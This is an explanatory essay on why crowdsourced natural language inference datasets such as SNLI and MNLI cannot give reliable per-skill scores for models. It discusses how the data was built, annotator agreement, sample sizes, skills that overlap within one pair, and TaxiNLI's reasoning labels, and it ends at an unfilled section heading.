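# Why most crowdsourced natural language inference datasets cannot show which kinds of reasoning a model can do

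## Natural language inference and how its large datasets were made

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two short texts, a premise that it takes as true and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Researchers have used the task since the 1990s to test how well software understands language. The two most popular datasets, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and its successor, the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), are very large and in English, and paid online workers wrote the hypotheses in both. A model's result on either is usually a single figure, the share of pairs it labels correctly. Whether the data can also give separate scores for skills such as handling negation or reasoning about time depends a good deal on how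 people made it.

### The three labels

*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) gives an example from SNLI in which one premise has three hypotheses. The premise is "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog." The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" is labeled entailment, and "A woman is sleeping" is labeled contradiction. "A woman is walking her dog" is labeled neutral, although a strict reader could object that a woman who is standing is not walking.

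*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of why people label premise-hypothesis pairs differently, gave annotators definitions that sound strict: the hypothesis is "definitely true" given the premise, "definitely false" given the premise, or the premise does not provide enough information to tell. In practice the standard is looser than the one in logic, where one sentence entails another only if the second is true under every interpretation that makes the first true. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out, "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever "tall" and "thin" mean, whereas the step from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight" depends on the meanings of the words. NLI includes both kinds of step and also draws on a good deal of common knowledge.

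Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini formally adopted a loose definition of entailment for the first public competition on the task, which they described in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text entailed a hypothesis if people would typically infer it from the text, and very probable inferences counted as true. In one pair, the text describes a shootout in May 1993 in which gunmen killed a cardinal. The hypothesis that he died in 1993 counts as true, although in theory he could have survived into 1994. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* calls this kind of definition "entailment by democracy". The 2005 competition had only two labels, true and false, and SNLI later popularised the three-way version. Many papers still use the competition's name for the task, recognising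 textual entailment (RTE), as a synonym for NLI.

### Why the task came to stand for understanding

In 2003 Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues, in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, argued that detecting entailment and contradiction is a minimal test for any system claimed to understand text. Anyone who understands "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing" can see that the sentences conflict. They thought the test necessary but not sufficient, because it covers how texts relate to each other but not how they relate to the world. They also liked that it doesn't depend on knowledge of a particular task, whereas a dialogue system may respond well because it knows its task thoroughly, even if it understands text poorly.

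They cautioned that although curing measles clears up the spots, counting spots is a poor measure of a cure if someone can bleach them off the skin. The large datasets later had this problem, because a model can often pick the right label from patterns the writers left in the wording (annotation artifacts) without doing the inference.

PASCAL's organisers had a more practical motive. Question answering, summarisation and machine translation all need to recognise when differently worded texts mean the same thing, and researchers in each area were building their own methods for this. The organisers wanted one generic task that could serve all of these areas. To answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?", for example, a system must recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory entails "Peugeot manufactures cars". A summariser should drop a sentence that the rest of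 the summary already entails.

NLI also appealed to machine-learning researchers because a system can succeed at it without solving any hard learning problem other than working out what sentences mean, as Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) observed in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, the paper that introduced MNLI. The system only has to choose among three labels, not generate text or build a complicated output. To choose well, though, it must cope with quantifiers, tense, belief, modality (words such as "might" and "should"), ambiguity and what each pronoun refers to. Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, a report on a competition that used MNLI, referred to "nearly the full complexity" of language understanding. This breadth makes a single NLI score attractive as a summary of a model, but it also makes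 the score hard to interpret, because models with quite different strengths may earn the same total.

### How workers wrote SNLI

Linguists built FraCaS, the first natural language inference dataset, by hand in the mid-1990s. It has only about 350 examples, sorted into nine classes of phenomena such as plurals, comparatives and temporal reference. The RTE competitions supplied fewer than a thousand examples each. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) wanted enough data to train neural networks, and they also wanted to remove an ambiguity in earlier datasets.

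"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same sinking; otherwise the pair is neutral. If annotators always assume that two sentences describe the same event, they get absurd contradictions, such as one between a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court and one about what the speaker had for lunch. If they never assume this, hardly any contradictions remain except between broad universal claims. Photo captions offered a way to avoid this problem, because a worker can assume that both sentences describe one scene, and the dog in the caption is very likely the only dog in that scene.

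Each job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, therefore started from a caption. Nearly all the captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that other crowd workers had written for about 30,000 photos. The worker saw the caption but not the photo, and used it and general knowledge of the world to write three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The definitely true caption was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. The form also had an optional box for reporting problems and a link to a page of frequently asked questions.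 That page grew as the work went on, and it warned workers against tricks such as reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few of them had tried.

The three boxes correspond to entailment, neutral and contradiction, so the labels are balanced by design. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 of them for development (tuning a model) and 10,000 for the final test, leaving 550,152 for training.

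Each worker received a label first and then wrote a sentence to fit it. Workers chose how to make the sentence fit, for example by naming a broader category, inventing a purpose, or putting the dogs on a couch. Bowman and colleagues left this choice open on purpose because earlier methods that edited existing sentences had given poorer examples. But they set no quotas for topics such as negation or location, so the mixture of reasoning in SNLI depends on what 2,500 people happened to think of. Hypotheses average 8.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 14.1 for premises.

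### Checking the labels

Bowman and colleagues then checked the labels on about a tenth of the corpus, some 57,000 pairs. They had four more workers label each pair, which gave it five labels including the writer's original. After deleting some random guesses from an early batch, they restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. A label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold label, which counts as the right answer. Pairs with no such label were marked with a dash and are usually left out of training and scoring.

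All five labels matched for 58.3% of the checked pairs, and 2% had no gold label. For another 6.8%, the majority label differed from the one intended by the person who wrote the sentence. This check covered all of the development and test sets but only about 37,000 of the training pairs. For the other 93% or so of the training pairs, the only evidence for the label is the writer's intention.

Raw agreement makes a task with few labels look more reliable than it is, because annotators who guess will often choose the same label. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this with the formula (P − E) / (1 − E), where P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who agree and E is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. SNLI's overall kappa is 0.70. Its three labels are about equally common, so E is roughly one third, which means two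 annotators agree about 80% of the time.

Agreement varies by label, with a kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. By the same arithmetic, when one annotator calls a pair a contradiction, a second will do so about 85% of the time; for neutral the figure is about 73%. For example, one SNLI premise reads "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", and its hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three annotators, including the hypothesis's writer, chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Bowman and colleagues attributed such disagreement partly to the limits of crowdsourcing and partly to real uncertainty in everyday inference, and they considered the overall agreement very high.

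For the purpose of separating kinds of reasoning, the agreement figures have a narrower meaning. Validators gave a label and no reason for it. Two of them could settle on "neutral" by different routes, one because the costume might not be a fairy's and the other because a smile does not prove happiness, and the data would record perfect agreement. (The annotators for *In the Eye of the Beholder* had to add a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6.)

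### What MNLI changed and what it kept

By 2017 the best models were within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI, which Williams and colleagues attributed to its use of image captions. A caption describes a concrete visible scene, so words about belief, obligation or time hardly matter in SNLI. Modal verbs appear in under 1% of its development pairs, compared with 28% in MNLI.

MNLI takes its premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English. Five supply both training and test data: fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test sets, so that researchers can test models on unfamiliar styles. These are the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and *Verbatim*, a magazine about language.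 One *Slate* premise, quite unlike a photo caption, is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", paired with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The gold label is neutral, though one validator chose entailment.

As before, a worker read one line and wrote three sentences about the situation, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. Williams and colleagues wrote five versions of the prompt to suit different genres and hired 387 annotators through a platform called Hybrid. Four more annotators again checked each development and test pair. This time the researchers labelled 1% of those pairs themselves and paid a one-dollar bonus whenever a validator's label matched theirs. No second annotator checked any of the 392,702 training pairs.

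| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 570,152 | about 433,000 |
| Source of premises | photo captions | ten genres of speech and writing |
| Mean premise length | 14.1 words | 22.3 words |
| Annotators | about 2,500 | 387 |
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual label matches gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold label matches writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

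Williams and colleagues expected annotators to agree less often on abstract premises, and were surprised when they did not. The material was harder for machines, though. ESIM, a neural network then close to the best on SNLI, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MNLI when trained on each dataset separately. MNLI covered a much wider range of language than SNLI, but the person writing each hypothesis still chose the inference.

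### Models trained on the pairs

The size of these datasets suited fine-tuning, which became the dominant method in the field in 2018. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text and training it further on a labelled dataset. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a network to guess hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned it by feeding it the premise and hypothesis together, adding one small output layer to choose among the labels, and adjusting every weight in the network over three passes through the data. It reached 86.7% accuracy on the MNLI test genres that also appear in training, 4.6 points above the previous best. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained the same design for longer on about ten times as much text and set a new record on MNLI.

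MNLI was by then the largest and most widely reported part of GLUE, a bundle of nine language-understanding datasets with a public leaderboard. That reporting mostly stopped with the arrival of large language models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found only one major release, GPT-3, that came with an NLI score. It also examined 40 MNLI items that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had got wrong according to the gold label, and found some room for interpretation in every one. On one of them, 31 of 100 human annotators agreed with the model. When a high-scoring model makes an error on MNLI, the cause may therefore be the gold label as much as the model.

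### What a record contains

Each entry in the released files contains the two sentences, identifiers, the gold label, the writer's label and, where validators checked the pair, their four labels. It also contains parses, which are computer-generated diagrams of each sentence's grammar. MNLI entries also include the genre.

SNLI and MNLI records have no field for the kind of reasoning a pair needs. SNLI pairs "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with "Some men are playing a sport", which requires knowing that soccer is a sport. In an MNLI pair from the 9/11 report, the hypothesis differs from the premise mainly in using "got" instead of "received". Both pairs have the gold label entailment, and nothing else in either record shows that the first depends on a broader category and the second on a synonym. Nangia and colleagues tagged 1,000 of the 20,000 MNLI development pairs for features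 such as negation and for whether they call for reasoning about quantity or time, but the training set has no such tags.

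## What it takes to score a model capability by capability

A model that labels 90% of MNLI correctly may be fairly good at every kind of reasoning in the dataset, or it may be excellent at paraphrase and very poor at arithmetic. To find out which, an evaluator would have to sort the test pairs by the reasoning they need and score the model on each group. This capability-wise analysis requires much more from the data than computing a single accuracy does.

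### What counts as a capability

The term "capability" comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a testing method called CheckList. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers often check a program's output for given inputs without looking at how it works inside. A capability in this sense is something a model should be able to do, judged only by its answers on some task. The same capability can involve different skills in different tasks. In sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), vocabulary includes recognising "This was a good flight" as praise. In spotting duplicate questions, it includes noticing that "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" differ. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested ten capabilities to start with, including negation, the order of events and robustness to typing errors, and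 expected users to add their own.

Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021), in *LoNLI*, applied the term to NLI and narrowed it to 17 kinds of reasoning. They describe a capability as "a feature a model is expected to possess" and add that their list does not correspond to human cognitive abilities. In one of their pairs, the premise is that Leslie reached the hospital at 6 AM and Julie at 11:30 AM, and the hypothesis is that Leslie got there first. A person would compare the two times, but a model that answers correctly may not have. Schlangen (2020) argues in *Targeting the Benchmark* that people may need a certain skill for a task only because they could never pick up the statistical patterns that a model can exploit. So people's need for temporal reasoning on a pair is poor evidence that a model used it.

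People can also reach the same label by different reasoning. *LiTEx* (2025) classifies the explanations that annotators give for the same NLI label and separates those that rely on the text from those that rely on world knowledge. When one annotator justifies "entailment" from the wording and another from knowledge of customs, it isn't obvious which capability the pair tests.

A capability also differs from a linguistic phenomenon, which is a feature of the text, such as a superlative or a modal verb. Tarunesh and colleagues' comparison capability covers several phenomena, including comparative adjectives, superlatives and whether two things are comparable at all. A phenomenon can also appear in a pair without affecting the inference. In one pair that Nangia and colleagues tagged for modality, the premise is that higher government saving leaves more resources for investment and "may put downward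 pressure on interest rates". The hypothesis concerns only the resources for investment, so a model can ignore "may". *TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) labels about 10,000 MNLI pairs by reasoning type and counts a trigger word, such as a negation, only if the inference depends on it.

MNLI also labels each example by genre, which makes it easy to break down scores by genre. Williams and colleagues reported that ESIM scored 74.8% on government documents and 67.9% on *Slate*. These scores help compare performance across styles of writing, but each one combines different kinds of reasoning. A travel guide, for example, can require spatial reasoning in one sentence and arithmetic in the next.

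Difficulty is easier to confuse with capability. "Jeff has 2 coins. Don has 1 coins" tests numerical comparison, and so would a pair about compound interest, but a model might get every pair of the first sort right and none of the second. If a model scores worse on spatial reasoning than on negation, the spatial examples may have been harder. Schlangen mentions a useful distinction from earlier work on AI benchmarks between a test's difficulty (how much ability it takes to beat chance) and its discrimination (how steeply the probability of a right answer rises with ability). Nearly every model would get full marks on very easy negation pairs, so researchers would learn little about which model handles negation best.

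### The argument and its six conditions

The case against using crowdsourced NLI data for capability-wise analysis rests on two premises. One is that a separate score for a capability is informative only if the data meet these conditions:

1. Someone has given the pairs reasoning labels, so that an evaluator knows which pairs need the capability.
2. There are enough such pairs for the score to be reasonably precise.
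3. The pairs isolate the capability, so that a failure on them is a failure of that skill and not of some other skill they also need.
4. There is no easier route to the right label, such as a telltale word in the hypothesis.
5. Each pair has a settled right answer.
6. Researchers have an affordable way to add what is missing, whether that is a new capability or harder examples of an old one.

The other premise is that most crowdsourced NLI datasets lack several of these. If both premises are true, such datasets cannot support the analysis, no matter how large they are or how carefully their makers checked the three inference labels.

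An affordable way to add examples is needed to keep a test useful, though a dataset that already covered everything could do without it. The other conditions directly affect whether a score can be interpreted at all, and most can be met to different degrees. Twenty examples, for instance, give only a very rough score. "Cannot support" therefore means that the resulting numbers would be too vague or ambiguous to act on.

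The second premise is an empirical claim, and later sections test it condition by condition. As released, SNLI and MNLI fail the first condition, and reasoning labels that researchers add afterwards may be less reliable than the inference labels. For *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018), annotators relabeled part of SNLI's test set. They agreed almost perfectly on the relation between the sentences (a kappa of 0.93) but much less on which linguistic tags applied (0.64).

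### How many examples a score needs

Accuracy measured on only a few examples is imprecise. If a model's true accuracy on some capability is p and the evaluator tests the model on n randomly chosen examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The measured accuracy will fall within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

Only 19 of the pairs that Joshi and colleagues labelled needed taxonomic knowledge, such as knowing that a pansy is a flower. If a model's true accuracy on such pairs is 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 19), or about 18 percentage points, so the model could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98%. This formula is only approximate for so few examples, but a more exact one would still give a wide margin.

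Comparing models is even harder. If two models have true accuracies of 90% and 70% and their errors are unrelated, the margin of error on the difference with 19 examples is about 25 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Testing both models on the same examples helps if they tend to fail on the same ones, but the benefit is limited with so few examples.

The obvious remedy is to label more pairs. The last column of this table assumes that taxonomic pairs turn up at the same rate throughout MNLI, about one in 530:

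| Examples of the capability | 95% margin at 80% accuracy | Pairs to label to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 points | about 10,000 |
| 100 | 8 points | 53,000 |
| 250 | 5 points | 132,500 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 530,000 |

MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, so at this rate the whole corpus would contain fewer than a thousand such examples. The rate is a guess from 19 cases. The margins of error are somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats examples as independent, but one worker wrote all three hypotheses for each premise and probably had writing habits.

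The same problem affected the first attempt to score MNLI models by phenomenon. Nangia and colleagues tagged 1,000 development pairs, but some tags covered only 2% or 3% of them, which is at most 30 pairs. On pairs from genres seen in training that need reasoning about quantity or time, three systems scored 50% and a fourth scored 33%. With 30 pairs or fewer, the margin of error around 50% is at least 18 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Nangia and colleagues limited their main conclusion to tags frequent enough to interpret, and found that none of these marked a much harder or easier part of the corpus.

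### When a pair needs two skills at once

More data would not isolate a single capability, because one premise-hypothesis pair can require several. For example, the premise "Irving is 350 miles from San Francisco and 570 miles from Miami" is paired with the hypothesis "Irving is nearer to San Francisco than Irving is to Miami". Tarunesh and colleagues classify such pairs as spatial reasoning but point out that they also need numerical understanding. A model has to know that fewer miles means nearer and that 350 is less than 570.

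Suppose a model gets the spatial step right in 90% of these pairs and the numerical step right in 80%, its failures on the two are unrelated, and it gets the label right only when both steps succeed. Its accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A model with the two figures swapped will also score 72%, as will one that always gets the spatial step right and gets the numerical step right 72% of the time. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time will score about 72% too. Testing on a million of these pairs would let an evaluator measure the 72% very precisely, but the evaluator still couldn't tell which skill to improve.

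If the evaluator scores each capability by accuracy on all pairs that need it, both get 72%, which is too low for both. Guessing makes the scores even harder to interpret, because a model that picks one of the three labels at random whenever a step fails will be right on a third of the remaining 28% and score about 81%.

Pairs that need only one of the skills make it possible to score each skill separately. If a model scores 72% on pairs that need both number comparison and spatial reasoning, and 80% without guessing on pairs that need only number comparison, its spatial accuracy must be 72/80, or 90%. Statistical methods can sometimes separate the skills in mixed data if enough pairs need each skill with and without the other, but they have to assume something about how the skills combine. In Joshi and colleagues' sample of MNLI, the average pair needed 1.6 of their categories, so pairs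 that needed more than one were common. Whether a pair needs only one skill also depends partly on how the skills are defined, since comparing distances could reasonably count as part of spatial reasoning.

### What a benchmark should measure

Schlangen sets out the reasoning that connects a score to a capability, which most papers leave implicit. A task, such as classifying the relation between two sentences, calls for a set of capabilities, and a dataset gives examples of the task. If competent speakers use those capabilities, then progress on the dataset is supposed to be progress towards modelling language use. This requires the dataset to represent the task well. In his example, accurate captions for photos of giraffes would be a poor dataset for describing images in general. A dataset also fails if a model can solve it without information that the task should require, as when an NLI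 model finds the label without using the premise.

In his view, a good benchmark task tests one ability "and nothing else" and clearly separates models that have more of that ability from models that have less. This is close to the isolation condition. By that standard, NLI as a whole is an odd choice, because its appeal was always that it involves so many abilities at once.

Two of his other points apply more broadly. The first is that researchers in language processing usually train on one part of a benchmark and test on another. This measures how well an algorithm can learn a capability from that dataset, so the score reflects both the model and its training data. The problem matters most for models fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI, and less for large language models tested on NLI without such training. The second is that there is no theory of how, or whether, language competence divides into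 capabilities that a system could learn separately. This is a problem for every capability-wise test, including the templated ones. The behavioural definition reduces it somewhat, because a developer can make good use of a low score on negation tests without believing that negation is a separate component of the model. But the developer shouldn't assume that fixing negation will leave everything else unchanged.

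In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a benchmark should test the full range of language behaviours in a task, with reliable labels and enough examples to detect real differences between models, and should not reward socially biased models. Bowman led the work on SNLI and helped create MNLI, yet he and Dahl judge the standard crowdsourcing method used for SNLI to be relatively poor at producing hard examples that test the intended phenomena. They write that existing datasets rely heavily on repetitive, easy cases and "often fail to isolate key behaviors".

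Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found about 20% of examples across several entailment datasets to be significantly ambiguous. Readers can reasonably disagree about such examples. Whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich", for instance, depends on what one calls a sandwich. A model can learn from training data which answer annotators usually give in these cases, and then outscore any single human, who is only reporting an opinion. If many of the sentence pairs used to score a capability are ambiguous, the score partly measures how well a model predicts majority opinion.

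The dataset size and cost they estimate make the scarcity problem worse. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand reliable examples under typical conditions, and detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Those numbers are for one overall score, so an evaluator who wants the same precision for each of 17 capabilities needs 17 times as many examples. A dataset of 500,000 pairs with ten inference labels each, and no other annotation, would cost over a million dollars at $15 an hour, assuming a minute to write a pair and 45 seconds to label one.

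Bowman and Dahl think expert-written test sets help diagnose specific failures but are counterproductive as broad benchmarks, because experts naturally write examples of what they already study. A set of tests for 17 capabilities could miss an eighteenth that matters a great deal in ordinary text. This is a serious point in favour of crowdsourcing, but it doesn't show that crowdsourced datasets can measure individual capabilities. A dataset may rank models well on language in general and still be bad at showing which skill a model lacks.

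### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem because they cannot observe traits such as extraversion directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. One way to check it is to see whether scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of different things (discriminant validity). For example, scores on a negation test should correlate with scores on other negation tests but not with scores on arithmetic tests. Overall NLI accuracy alone does not allow this check for any of the skills it combines.

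In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, using 29 expert reviewers. About 61% of the benchmarks defined what they measured as a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately, though they allow that a combined measure can help when no single one is adequate. They also recommend checking for unrelated skills that affect the score. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample starts too late to include SNLI or MNLI. Still, the faults clearly aren't limited to NLI. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, draws on reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic, and the reviewers suggest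 annotating how much of each skill every problem requires.

Statistical methods would not remove the need for this labelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis, estimates hidden capabilities from the pattern of many models' scores on many tests. Earlier attempts using methods from psychology had produced a main factor that mostly reflected model size. Kearns's statistical model assumes that size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and it predicted results on held-out tests better than a rival method did. But this approach requires many separately scored tests, and an NLI accuracy is one number. A researcher could treat every NLI pair as a small test and look for pairs that models tend to get right or wrong together, but someone would still have to read each cluster and label the skill it represents.

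### The objection that nobody built the datasets for this

SNLI and MNLI do not give capability scores, but they were never meant to. Williams and colleagues state that MNLI's main purpose was to enable large evaluations that capture more of the complexity of modern English, with transfer between genres as a further aim. This is a sound defence of the people who made the datasets, but their intentions don't affect what the data can support.

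The two purposes were also never that distinct. The MNLI paper recommends NLI partly because it demands many skills, and Schlangen quotes the passage as an example of the usual informal argument from task to capabilities. A reader who accepts that argument will take a high score as evidence of all those skills.

Williams and colleagues also tried to break down their models' scores, using keywords and automatic grammar tags to mark pairs containing quantifiers, belief verbs, conditionals and so on. The models' average accuracy on each group stayed within about three points of the overall figure. The method would tend to give that result even if the models were better at some kinds of reasoning than others. Pronouns appeared in 68% of the development pairs and quantifiers in 63%, so at least 31% of pairs belonged to both groups, and groups that large are bound to resemble the whole. The models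 did slightly better on pairs with negation, 48% of which were contradictions. Williams and colleagues suspected that the models were using negation as a clue to the label, in which case the highest of these scores would partly reflect that clue rather than reasoning.

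## Labelling examples by the reasoning they need

Neither SNLI nor MNLI records what kind of reasoning a pair needs, so anyone who wants a separate score for each kind has to label the pairs afterwards. Joshi and colleagues did this for 10,071 MNLI pairs in *TaxiNLI*, the most direct attempt to add reasoning labels to a large crowdsourced dataset. Getting two people to give a pair the same label has proved a bigger obstacle than cost, the usual explanation for the lack of such labels.

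### The taxonomy and the questionnaire

Joshi and colleagues divided reasoning into three groups. Linguistic reasoning uses only the two texts. It covers words with the same meaning, changes in sentence structure, and verbs such as "know", which imply that what follows them is true (factivity). Logical reasoning may involve steps beyond the text. It covers connectives such as "not", "or" and "if", and deductions about space, time, cause and what a pronoun refers to. Knowledge covers facts about the world and about categories (taxonomic knowledge). The groups contain 15 categories, and a pair can belong to several.

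The sample has about 1,000 pairs from each of MNLI's ten genres, with the three inference labels nearly balanced. More than three quarters of the pairs come from the development sets, so evaluators can use them to score models trained on MNLI.

Joshi and colleagues judged ordinary crowdsourcing too costly for labelling reasoning. Workers can start writing hypotheses after reading a short prompt, but before they can label reasoning they have to learn 15 definitions and how to tell the categories apart. A project that divides its pairs among hundreds of workers would have to pay to train each of them.

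They instead trained two annotators individually and gave them a questionnaire in which each answer determined the next question. This turned a long list of definitions into a series of small decisions. For neutral pairs, the annotators also recorded whether the premise and hypothesis shared a topic, a subject or an object. They gave no reasoning label to neutral pairs whose sentences were unrelated, since there was no inference to classify.

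### What MNLI and SNLI contain

K, Sathe and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance*, translated the TaxiNLI pairs into nine languages and counted the pairs in each category, merging some related ones:

| Group | Category | Pairs | Share of 10,071 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | syntactic | 2,877 | 29% |
| Linguistic | lexical | 2,724 | 27% |
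| Linguistic | factivity | 1,648 | 16% |
| Logical | causal | 2,353 | 23% |
| Logical | relational, spatial, temporal, coreference | 2,038 | 20% |
| Logical | quantifier, conditional, comparative | 1,791 | 18% |
| Logical | boolean ("and", "or") | 1,601 | 16% |
| Logical | negation | 1,376 | 14% |
| Knowledge | world, taxonomic | 602 | 6% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because many pairs need more than one kind of reasoning. The average of 1.6 categories per pair comes from the notes to the released data, while Joshi and colleagues' paper gives an average of about two.

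The taxonomy also included mathematical reasoning, but the annotators never used that category because, according to Tarunesh and colleagues, pilot studies had found too few MNLI pairs that needed it. Taxonomic knowledge remained a category, with 19 pairs.

The labels also showed that some kinds of reasoning go with particular answers. Syntactic pairs lean towards entailment and negation pairs towards contradiction.

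SNLI would be even poorer material, because belief, modality and time hardly matter in its captions. Keyword counts by Williams and colleagues mostly support this. Belief verbs such as "think" occur in under 1% of SNLI's development pairs and 19% of MNLI's. Comparatives and superlatives occur in 3% and 17% respectively, and conditionals in 4% and 15%.

The 19% of SNLI's development pairs that contain a time word are only an apparent exception, because a caption can include "then" or "today" without anyone having to reason about time. In MNLI, 36% of development pairs contain a time word, but when Nangia and colleagues tagged a sample of the development pairs, they found reasoning about quantity or time in only 3% of the pairs from genres seen in training and 8% of the others. Keyword counts are easy to produce, but they can overstate how much material a dataset has for testing a skill.

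### Results by category

Joshi and colleagues scored models on each category. BERT and RoBERTa, the fine-tuned networks then at the top of the leaderboards, reached near-perfect accuracy in some categories, a large improvement on earlier systems. They handled negation easily but did poorly on causal reasoning and on coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). Some categories were also hard for the older type of network, which suggests that the examples themselves were difficult and that the weakness was not specific to one design.

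These models are long out of date, so their scores are not evidence about current systems. But the results show that reasoning labels can reveal differences that a single accuracy figure would hide. K and colleagues found something similar when they tested how well models fine-tuned in English worked in other languages. For the stronger of their two models, accuracy fell by about 8 points on negation pairs and by more than 12 on lexical and syntactic ones. Performance on negation also transferred well on a separate set of pairs that they labelled afresh.

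### How often two annotators agreed

TaxiNLI's weak point is agreement between annotators on the categories. The average kappa was 0.226, compared with 0.70 for SNLI's inference labels, and a measure of overlap between the annotators' choices was 0.241. Joshi and colleagues considered the agreement on categories reasonable.

Their view has some merit. An annotator can tick any of 15 boxes for each pair, and kappa tends to be low for boxes that people rarely tick. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, a kappa from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as fair agreement. But a worked example suggests that the labels are rather poor for sorting test pairs.

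Suppose two annotators each mark 20% of pairs as spatial. If they marked pairs at random, they would agree on 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). With a kappa of 0.226, they agree on about 75%, but in nine tenths of those cases they agree that the pair is not spatial. When one annotator marks a pair as spatial, the other does so only about 38% of the time.

Suppose a model gets 60% of the truly spatial pairs right and 90% of the rest, and one annotator is always correct. If an evaluator sorts the pairs by the other annotator's labels, the model will score about 79% on the pairs labelled spatial and 85% on the others, so the measured gap is about 7 points instead of 30. When both annotators use a category equally often and one is always correct, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by kappa. If both make mistakes independently, it is the real gap multiplied by the square root of kappa,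 which here would be about 14 points.

Labels this noisy will therefore make a model's accuracy look more even across kinds of reasoning than it is. This is some reason to believe the differences that Joshi and colleagues found, since they appeared despite the noise, and to distrust any finding that a model is about equally good at everything. Such a difference may still have another cause, such as most negation pairs having the same answer.

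K and colleagues in effect ran a second check by training native speakers of Hindi, Spanish and Swahili in much the same way and having them label 200 translated pairs. They compared these labels with the English ones using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the new annotators mark most of the same categories and few others. The scores were 0.22 for Hindi, 0.25 for Spanish and 0.21 for Swahili.

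Bad machine translation accounts for some of this, but probably not most. The Swahili annotators called 37% of their pairs fully garbled and the Hindi annotators only 9%, yet the two languages scored almost the same. In interviews, annotators described different ways of reasoning about the same pair. For example, "I'm from New York" and "I'm from Texas" were translated perfectly into Swahili, but the Swahili annotator thought about the distance between the two places and chose spatial reasoning, while the English annotator chose world knowledge. It's hard to say either was wrong.

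Some disagreements were plain mistakes. K and colleagues call one of the English labels dubious, which marks a pair about academics needing funding as temporal. The categories also seem to have drifted between projects. TaxiNLI labels 23% of its pairs as causal. When K and colleagues labelled 1,435 pairs from XNLI, an extension of MNLI to 15 languages, they marked only 61 as causal, or about 4%. The shares for negation and "and"/"or" hardly changed. The two samples may differ, but a fivefold drop in one category looks more like a change in how people applied the definition.

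### What expert labels cost

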